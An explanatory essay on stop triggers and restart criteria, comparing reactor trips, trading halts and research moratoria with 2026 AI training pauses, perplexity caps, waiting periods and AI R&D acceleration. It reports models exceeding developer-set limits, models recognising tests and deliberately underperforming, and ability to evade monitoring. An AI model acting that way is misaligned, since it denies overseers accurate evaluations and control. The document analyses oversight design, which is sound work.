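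Part of the trouble was that nearly half of the shares the funds held opened late on the New York Stock Exchange, which made the funds hard to value. Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though all of Nasdaq's shares had opened on time.

The reopening rules made matters worse. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the funds, limited its auction prices. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the limits left many orders unfilled and slowed the funds' recovery. If a share's main exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes, other exchanges could start trading it without an auction price to guide them. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) also blamed inconsistencies in when and how exchanges responded.

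The exchanges agreed on a remedy, which the SEC approved in January 2017. The main change, set out in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), is that a pause now lasts until the main exchange has reopened the share. Other exchanges must wait until then, and may resume only when there are limits on how far the new price can move. If a technical fault prevents the main exchange from reopening the share, the others may resume after ten minutes, with price limits three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds.

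The exchanges that run electronic auctions also began widening their auction limits during a long pause, by 5% every five minutes according to NYSE's *Amendment 12 Overview*. The Federal Register order for NYSE Arca specifies that the range widens only in the direction of the unfilled orders. In the example, 5% of $20 is $1, so a limit of $22 would take 25 minutes to reach $27. That is a long wait, but the fund would then reopen at a price both buyers and sellers accepted and would be less likely to stop again. After the first ten minutes, the exchange can reopen trading in the fund as soon as the orders match.

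The exchanges had thus replaced a restart after a fixed time with one that depends on a result. The condition is relaxed gradually as time passes, but it still has to be met. The exchanges expected the change to reduce repeated pauses, and the price-band system is still in use. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) extended it to overnight trading last August.

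### How three moratoria ended

The people who called the best-known moratoria on research and drilling gave less thought to how they would end.

| Moratorium | Stated condition for ending | What had happened by the end | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu research, 2012–13 | 60 days of discussion | A year of discussion; some governments had set safety conditions, but the United States had not | The researchers |
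| Research funding, 2014–17 | A new federal policy | The health department had adopted a review framework | NIH |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | 30 November, or earlier if the Interior Secretary thought drilling could proceed safely | New safety rules; Macondo sealed | The Interior Secretary |

The flu researchers ended their own pause in January 2013, writing that it had achieved its aims in some countries and was close to doing so in others. This claim was hard to disprove because the pause had never depended on a particular finding. The researchers also wanted to get back to work, and argued that delay was risky because the virus might become transmissible on its own. But they asked colleagues in the United States, or with American funding, to wait until the US government had decided its conditions. The government published a procedure for reviewing such grants the next month. This met a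 real condition for restarting in those laboratories, but elsewhere the people who wanted to resume had decided for themselves that they could.

The 2014 funding pause has the clearest ending. The White House had said that it would last until the government adopted a new policy, and in January 2017 officials specified what kind of review would satisfy that condition. The health department adopted one that December, and NIH lifted the pause the same day. The pause had lasted three years, so it does not look as if pressure to resume ended it, though exemptions granted along the way had relieved some of that pressure. But the condition required only that a review exist, and a government can meet such a condition with a weak policy as easily as with a strong one. The department did not publish the names of its reviewers, and they considered very few projects.

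Both the condition for resuming drilling and the pressure to resume it mattered in the drilling moratorium. Salazar had justified his second order by citing doubts about blowout preventers, the shortage of spill ships, and doubts that companies could contain a blowout in deep water. By the time he lifted the moratorium on 12 October, his department had issued new rules on well design and equipment, and crews had permanently sealed Macondo, which freed the spill ships. The companies still had no proven system for containing another blowout.

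Meanwhile Mary Landrieu, a senator from Louisiana, was blocking the confirmation of the president's budget director over the moratorium, and congressional elections were three weeks away. Even without that pressure, the new rules would have justified much of Salazar's decision, but they don't explain why he could not wait for the containment system. In practice the rigs still had to wait until 28 February 2011, when the department first approved a new deepwater well of the kind it had stopped. By then companies had shown that they could contain a blowout. The department had moved the unmet condition from the moratorium to the individual permits, so it could still stop a company that was not ready.

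### Setting the condition and choosing the judge

People should write a restart criterion before the stop, because afterwards they are tempted to choose a condition they can already meet. In February 1983 Salem had no formal procedure for reviewing a reactor trip, so its staff investigated the faults they knew about and restarted once they had dealt with them. They would have found it awkward to skip a written question about whether the safety systems had worked. A rule written early can still be a bad one, as the ten-minute rule for shares showed, but the exchanges could see where that rule had failed because they had more than a thousand halts to examine. People who write a restart rule for a rare event won't have that many cases to learn from, so they will need to rehearse it.

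As with approving a bypass, someone other than the party losing money should decide whether the condition for restarting is met. The owner of a large reactor loses almost $1 million in electricity sales each day the reactor is shut down. An AI company that pauses its own training, as OpenAI did in 2026, also has a reason to resume early.

An outside judge also needs to see the evidence before the company filters or disturbs it. Gilinsky complained about missing violations, but some of the physical evidence at Salem was also lost. Soon after the second failure, somebody lubricated all but one of the stuck attachments, and investigators could no longer make the lubricated ones stick. The remaining one was later damaged. In its guidelines, the NRC now tells plants to preserve whatever an independent investigator would need.

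A judge who loses nothing from delay may be too slow to allow a restart, and a written criterion can help prevent that too. The NIH laboratory at Fort Detrick, for example, had no published conditions for reopening. If the criterion also requires the judge to answer by a set date and explain any refusal, the company has less reason to fear that a short stop will become permanent, and less reason to resist stopping.

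## AI stop triggers proposed and used in 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and decided for itself when to resume. That autumn, its chief scientist proposed a measured limit for every leading developer, and Anthropic's chief executive proposed a mandatory waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

Both OpenAI pauses followed incidents in which the company's models went beyond the limits their developers had set, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) on the first and Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) on the second. OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. It lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. The company also moved resources to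 safety work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the added monitoring requires about 20% more computing during development.

Altman said at the time that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Amodei sounded less sure a month later, in his September essay. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should act as if OpenAI's July incident had been its own.

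Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its own most capable models, and did not resume until 1 October. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

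Beaumont reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a restart criterion of a sort, but it specifies no particular safeguard and leaves the judgement to the company that was losing money. Altman and Brockman's essay doesn't mention an outside verifier either. On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is a better criterion because outsiders can read the documentation and challenge it.

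On the same day, OpenAI delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Delaying a release is a much weaker measure than stopping training, because the developer can keep using the model and building its successor.

OpenAI has since made its halts faster. A halt order now cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes alignment tests for models that staff use internally. Both decisions to pause, though, came only after an incident.

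### Pachocki's limit on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal, published four days later, would give developers a number to watch. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers then check how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

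Researchers also call this number the loss. They measure it on the base model, after pretraining on a very large body of text and before reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI has tracked the loss privately since at least 2019 and now tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data.

The first and last columns below come from the summary of Pachocki's figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the geometric average probability the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

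| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities |

The last row is an extrapolation. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what those capabilities would be, and that developers might not be testing for them today. He wants companies to agree on a series of common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross the first until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects today's main methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well as models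 improve, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

He did not propose a number for the first limit. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that several OpenAI employees quickly explained that this was not yet a specific proposal. Pachocki has since told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point".

Choosing the number well would be hard, because nothing like a reactor's accident analysis connects a loss of 0.70 to any particular harm. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The only argument for a limit near 0.70 is therefore that the last comparable fall in loss brought large surprises.

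There may be little time to decide. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

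The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's way of measuring loss caused some of that bend in the curve. OpenAI's test set is small and consists of code, which recent models have trained on more heavily. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the acceleration but accepts that it might.

### Comparing scores between laboratories

The companies have no common scale on which to set a common limit. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but Anthropic measures its models on its own code, so nobody can compare the two curves directly.

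The companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, and the second model appears much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison of loss per token would count against Anthropic.

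Testers can meet this objection by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by using the same text for everyone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set fairly easily. Somebody would have to keep that text secret and out of every company's training data, which is another reason to want an outside body, though Pachocki's post does not name one.

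### Making the score look worse

A developer subject to a limit on loss would want to raise its model's loss without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A less obvious trick would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.68, and its developer makes it move 8% of its probability at every step to a meaningless symbol. Every correct token now gets 92% of its previous probability, which raises the loss by about 0.08, back up to 0.76. When staff use the model, they set it to ignore the symbol, and it works exactly as before.

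An inspector with access to the model would find that one quickly. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to retrain a model briefly to bring out any ability its developer has hidden. They worry more about ambiguous cases. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits text, but either change could raise the measured loss. The auditor would then have to decide whether the company had cheated.

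Kaplan thinks a company could evade the limit very easily, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Davidmanheim agrees that a company could easily sabotage its loss score on purpose, but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game. Larsen and colleagues also prefer a numerical limit to a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a plausible safety case. These views are compatible, because loss may be a fairly robust measure when somebody inspects the model but nearly worthless otherwise.

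### Progress after pretraining

The more serious objection is that pretraining is only part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 had much more reinforcement learning and scored 142.5, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

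Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in the almost three years between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, whose losses differ little. A regulator who watched only the loss would have seen few signs of the progress made in that time, most of which came from later stages of training.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a general capability index from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models of the period, whose losses were also falling, improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast.

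If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The uncertainty range is wide, at 35% to 75% of the original speed, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to closed models. The estimate could also understate the progress that would remain under a cap, because companies would put more money and talent into everything it did not cover. His results were similar on code and on web text, which slightly weakens the complaint that OpenAI's test set is all code.

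Kaplan expects that shift of effort and considers it dangerous. If a reinforcement learning task rewards the wrong thing, the model can learn to pursue it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of such tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore slow progress while encouraging training that is more likely to produce misbehaviour. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They think it could probably then find a way to build smarter systems within the cap.

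Larsen and colleagues also describe a problem they call an overhang. While the cap holds, researchers keep finding better training methods that they cannot yet use at full scale. If somebody steals those methods, or the companies lift the cap, capability could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the cap. Nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem in some form. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap because time gained now is worth something even if some of it is lost later, and because companies that had agreed on one limit could extend it.

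Kaplan would keep the loss as one of several measures, along with a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last is closest to the danger he and Pachocki both have in mind, but it is the hardest to measure, as Anthropic's doubts about its own count of code show. Kaplan also wants outside evaluators working inside the companies.

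### Waiting periods

Amodei proposed a speed limit as one of five principles for American legislation. He argued that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, ranging from routine jobs AI companies have used AI for over many years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model that might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. In a passage quoted by Lifland, he suggested setting the limit as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

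A waiting period begins whenever a company finishes a significantly better model and ends on a set date, as a trading halt does, so no one has to know which score is dangerous. If the model is harmless, the wait only delays its use in research by two or three months. But "significantly" needs a definition, or a company could release a series of small improvements and claim that none qualifies. An inspector would also have to know what staff were using the new model for, because improving the next model and fixing ordinary software can look similar.

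Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. The AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works, ran both versions through its model of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

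These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Each rule delays the full automation of AI research by roughly the length of a single wait. One reason may be that staff can keep using older models during the wait, so research slows but does not stop.

The group also estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. A company can therefore announce a pause that is longer than a 14-day wait but achieves much less, because whether other research also stops matters more than how long the pause lasts.

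Lifland would like a longer wait but prefers a different measure, a cap on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how it could work. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and uses the rest mainly to serve customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

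That is a much longer delay than a waiting period would give, though the estimate comes from rough modelling by the proposal's own advocates, who say they are not very confident in any given detail. The cap would apply from the start, so nobody would have to recognise a danger first. But the auditor would need to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, and Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define the difference precisely.

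### AI research thresholds in company policies

The three leading American developers already have written thresholds for AI that can do AI research. The table summarises the 2025 versions of their safety policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company | First threshold | Second threshold |
|---|---|---|
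| OpenAI | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |
| Anthropic | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Can dramatically speed up the scaling of AI |
| Google DeepMind | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Can replace any Google team working on AI, at similar cost |

At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, crossing a threshold mainly called for stronger security and a written argument that the risks were acceptable. If a model reaches OpenAI's upper level, "Critical", the company must "halt further development" until it has specified suitable safeguards and security standards for that level, Fortune (2026) reported in July. OpenAI writes those standards itself, so it can meet the condition for continuing. When Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in September, the company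 strengthened its safeguards and carried on.

People have already disagreed about when that level applies. In July, safety experts told Fortune that the behaviour of OpenAI's models might mean the company had already crossed its own threshold. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That was a reason to update it, but OpenAI was making the changes while critics thought the existing rule required it to stop.

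OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is met by either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress at a pace that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The second test would be met only after substantial progress had already occurred. Three months at five times the 2024 pace, for example, would equal fifteen months of progress at the 2024 pace.

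In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, gave the company's more recent position. He wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that OpenAI should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". He asked governments for common ways to measure progress towards it and for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that OpenAI would put safety standards ahead of capability growth if it could not have both. The piece sets out clear priorities but does not specify which result should stop a training run.

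### Who can call a stop

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. None of the three companies appears to have published a rule that lets any employee halt a training run, the way any worker on an American offshore rig can halt a job.

Employees have influence. Beaumont reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised concerns, and Siddiqui links the company's more cautious attitude that month partly to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. But researchers who raise concerns have to persuade a manager, and those who resign can no longer stop anything inside the company.

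The largest collective effort by employees was "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter to the US government. Chief executives also signed it, which made it harder to dismiss, but it was a request to government and did not oblige any signatory's company to stop. Axios noted in August that the companies had all adopted the milder word "pacing" and that none was stopping. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and having outsiders confirm that they had.

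Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He would require them by law at every leading company and let the government block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes, because the science of assessing AI risk is too weak to settle most close cases.

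### Amodei's case against a full pause, and the case for one

Amodei thinks the pause people called for in 2023 would have been pointless. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about more dangerous systems. Today's models can do both, and he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

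On its own, this argument for more time supports a pause at least as well as a slowdown. His objection to stopping depends on his other claims, that authoritarian states might get ahead and that people would wait longer for the benefits. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a kind of pause trigger, but he does not say what evidence would activate it.

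Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States cannot do it alone. The immediate pause he wants would also show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, a domestic slowdown might work without China's agreement. The dispute remains unsettled because nobody knows how to measure how close researchers are to solving alignment.

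Other critics doubt that careful management can make the risk small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example while staying at the frontier encourages rivals to copy its speed as well as its precautions. Mowshowitz also considers even Anthropic's best precautions badly inadequate. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers agree on rules, because the risk is high and its exact size is unknown.

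A full pause also needs a restart criterion. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. The same problem applies to Pachocki's milestone for monitoring. Lifland gives a partly political answer, that the United States should resume if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless, but as slowly as it can without losing its lead.

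## What the cases share, and where they stop fitting self-accelerating AI research

The people who designed these arrangements gave very different answers to the six questions about stop triggers. OpenAI's training pauses of 2026 come last.

| Arrangement | What people measure | Where the line lies | False alarms | Gaming or disabling | Who acts | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Neutron flux, pressure, water level | Accident analysis, less instrument error | Voting between channels | Staff bypass trips; rules require locks and time limits | Automatic | Owner finds the cause; regulator decides in serious cases |
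| Nuclear emergency classes | State of three barriers; dose off site | Each dose threshold is ten times the last | Staff confirm readings | Staff may delay; they have 15 minutes | Emergency director | Not a stop |
| US trading halt | S&P 500 | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20%, by judgement | Exchanges moved the line after mistakes | Traders may sell early | Exchanges, by rule | 15 minutes, then an auction; next day after a 20% fall |
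| Austin's COVID-19 stages | Hospital admissions | Simulated epidemics | Seven-day average | State contested the city's orders | City officials | At least 14 days at each level |
| Research moratoria | Usually nothing | A definition of the work | Exemptions | Researchers dispute the definition | Scientists or funders | New rules, or the researchers' decision |
| Stop-work authority | A worker's judgement | Imminent danger | Thank the worker anyway | Fear of reprisal | Anyone on site | One named person, in writing |
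| OpenAI's pauses | Incidents | None set beforehand | Company's judgement | Company judges itself | Company leaders | Company is confident in its safeguards |

The arrangements that worked best rely on a measurement that is close to the harm and hard for an interested party to influence. Austin's officials watched admissions because a shortage of tests could hide cases, and no single trader can easily push the whole S&P 500 down 7%. The designers set the threshold before anyone knew when it would be crossed, and crossing it started a machine or a countdown. They also revised the threshold when it failed, as the exchanges did after 1997 and 2010. The bird flu researchers' 60-day pause had none of these features, and it ended when the researchers decided they could resume work.

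### No known limit to count back from

Reactor engineers set trip limits by starting from conditions that would damage the plant, but AI developers have no comparable threshold. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes. Safety researchers fear what might happen if AI systems reached recursive self-improvement and people had also lost control of them. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, points out that reaching recursive self-improvement would not be dangerous in itself.

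One answer is to set a very low limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, because nobody knows what scale becomes dangerous and too high a limit could be disastrous. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many calculations.

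The exchanges also chose 7% without a calculation, but a mistaken halt stops trading for 15 minutes. A limit this low would stop frontier training on the first day, making it more a moratorium than a trigger. It would also need regular lowering, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model as algorithms improve. The safety margin under a fixed limit would shrink, much as it does when a sensor drifts between calibrations.

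Another answer is to stay a fixed amount of time away from the danger. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from having a bomb, a margin that arms-control experts call breakout time. In September 2026 a supporter of an AI pause similarly proposed that governments permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two or three years to reach dangerous capabilities. If that estimate was wrong, the true margin should still be at least a year. Governments could lower the permitted level if somebody leaked a better training method, or lengthen the margin by limiting how many chips anyone could hold.

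AI breakout time would allow for the time people need to notice a violation and respond. It also accounts for the fact that AI progress can speed up further progress, whereas enriching half the uranium for a bomb does not speed up the other half. But somebody must still define "dangerous" and forecast how long the remaining work would take. The proposal's author thought full recursive self-improvement was one to two years away, so by that estimate the margin was already gone. He or she proposed destroying some existing models, probably including GPT-6, which is far more than any company has offered to do.

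The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is trying to define the line between routine AI development and true self-improvement. Jackson, its director for AI security research, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell the two apart and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. On its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page, the institute reports broad agreement that self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like."

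Rules based on how a model is used have an advantage over rules based only on its capability. Suppose two laboratories have the same model, but one uses it to write code that engineers review, while the other lets it choose experiments, run them and start training its successor without asking anyone. A rule that no model may start a large training run without human approval would affect only the second laboratory, and an inspector could check compliance without knowing how capable the model was. The rule would work like a chemical plant's interlock, and it would fail in the same way if people routinely gave approval without reviewing the request.

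### A thirty-day lag

The lag formula for epidemics applies to anything that doubles steadily. Suppose people need 30 days to measure a model, agree on what the result means and stop the work. The doubling times here are illustrative.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 30-day lag | Where to set the line, as a share of the highest tolerable level |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.26-fold | 79% |
| 60 days | 1.41-fold | 71% |
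| 30 days | 2-fold | 50% |
| 15 days | 4-fold | 25% |

If AI research speeds itself up, the doubling time will shorten. Suppose the first doubling takes 90 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. After about 375 days, the doubling time is 15 days. A 30-day lag then allows nearly fivefold growth, because the doubling time keeps shrinking during the lag. A committee that chose its line a year earlier, allowing for 1.26-fold growth during the lag, would badly overshoot it.

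The same arithmetic applies to breakout time. With a steady doubling time of 90 days, a stopping point set one year before the dangerous level is at about a seventeenth of that level. With a doubling time of 15 days, it is at about one twenty-millionth, so in practice people would have to stop before growth became that fast.

A trigger based on the rate of growth, as in some reactor trips, could give earlier warning, but a rate takes time to measure. The best published estimate of the pace at Anthropic covers roughly the year to October 2026. It came out on 5 November, about seven months after the middle of that period.

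A more useful model may be the limit reactor designers place on how much reactivity the loss of any one control rod can add. A developer could similarly limit how much computing power an automated research system may use before a person approves more. This would limit how much growth could occur in the time people need to respond.

### Is AI research accelerating?

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a general capability index since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval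 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

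Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the company was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. The case for a sustained acceleration also depends on models that the public cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result unsurprising but accepts that public models alone could support a different explanation, in which progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

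Google DeepMind found much less. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nonetheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

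Both statements could be true, since by Amdahl's law AI could greatly speed up parts of the work without making the whole process much faster. But the article also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule, which is harder to reconcile with the October finding. I would give more weight to the technical assessment than to an interview.

If the October finding holds across the industry, the slow end of the lag table applies and a committee has time to meet. That would weaken the case for automatic trips, but developers would still gain by agreeing on the conditions early.

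In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that METR's estimate implies a much larger change in researchers' work. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI capability grows through more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

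Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding up algorithmic progress by a given factor requires speeding up labour by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must speed up by a factor of four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find, so she puts today's figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff report about twelve, but this is weak support for her estimate. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

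If better AI models keep speeding up the researchers, the gains could compound, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in the same model, when ideas get harder to find, research labour has to keep speeding up just to hold the pace of progress steady.

Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold based on this rate. Under the July 2026 version, the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

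The threshold as written is an estimate of two, with no margin for error. A reactor engineer who wanted to catch a true doubling would set the trip at an estimate of about 1.4, because the top of METR's interval is about 1.5 times its central estimate. METR's main figure would be well above that setting, and the figure that includes other companies' models would be very close to it. The lower setting would also cause more false alarms.

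### Tests that wear out

A pressure gauge works as well on its thousandth reading as on its first, but AI tests become less useful as models improve. If a model solves 96 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 98, the difference could be due to chance, yet the successor might be far more capable. METR's evaluators describe this problem in the title of their latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

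Models can also recognise some tests, as researchers found repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, and might then behave better or perform worse than usual. Google DeepMind considered deliberate underperformance as a separate question when it assessed whether Gemini 4 Argon could help with biological and chemical weapons. Reactor engineers can test a sensor that reads low, estimate the error and allow for it, but a model that underperforms on purpose might do so only when the result matters.

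Evaluators can replace worn-out tests and keep the new ones secret. They can also watch the model during ordinary work, when it has less reason to suspect a test. Even a compromised test still has some value, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one. A high score is good evidence of the ability unless the answers have leaked or the model has cheated, but a low score may mean little. A developer could therefore use such a test to trigger a stop but should not rely on it to permit a restart.

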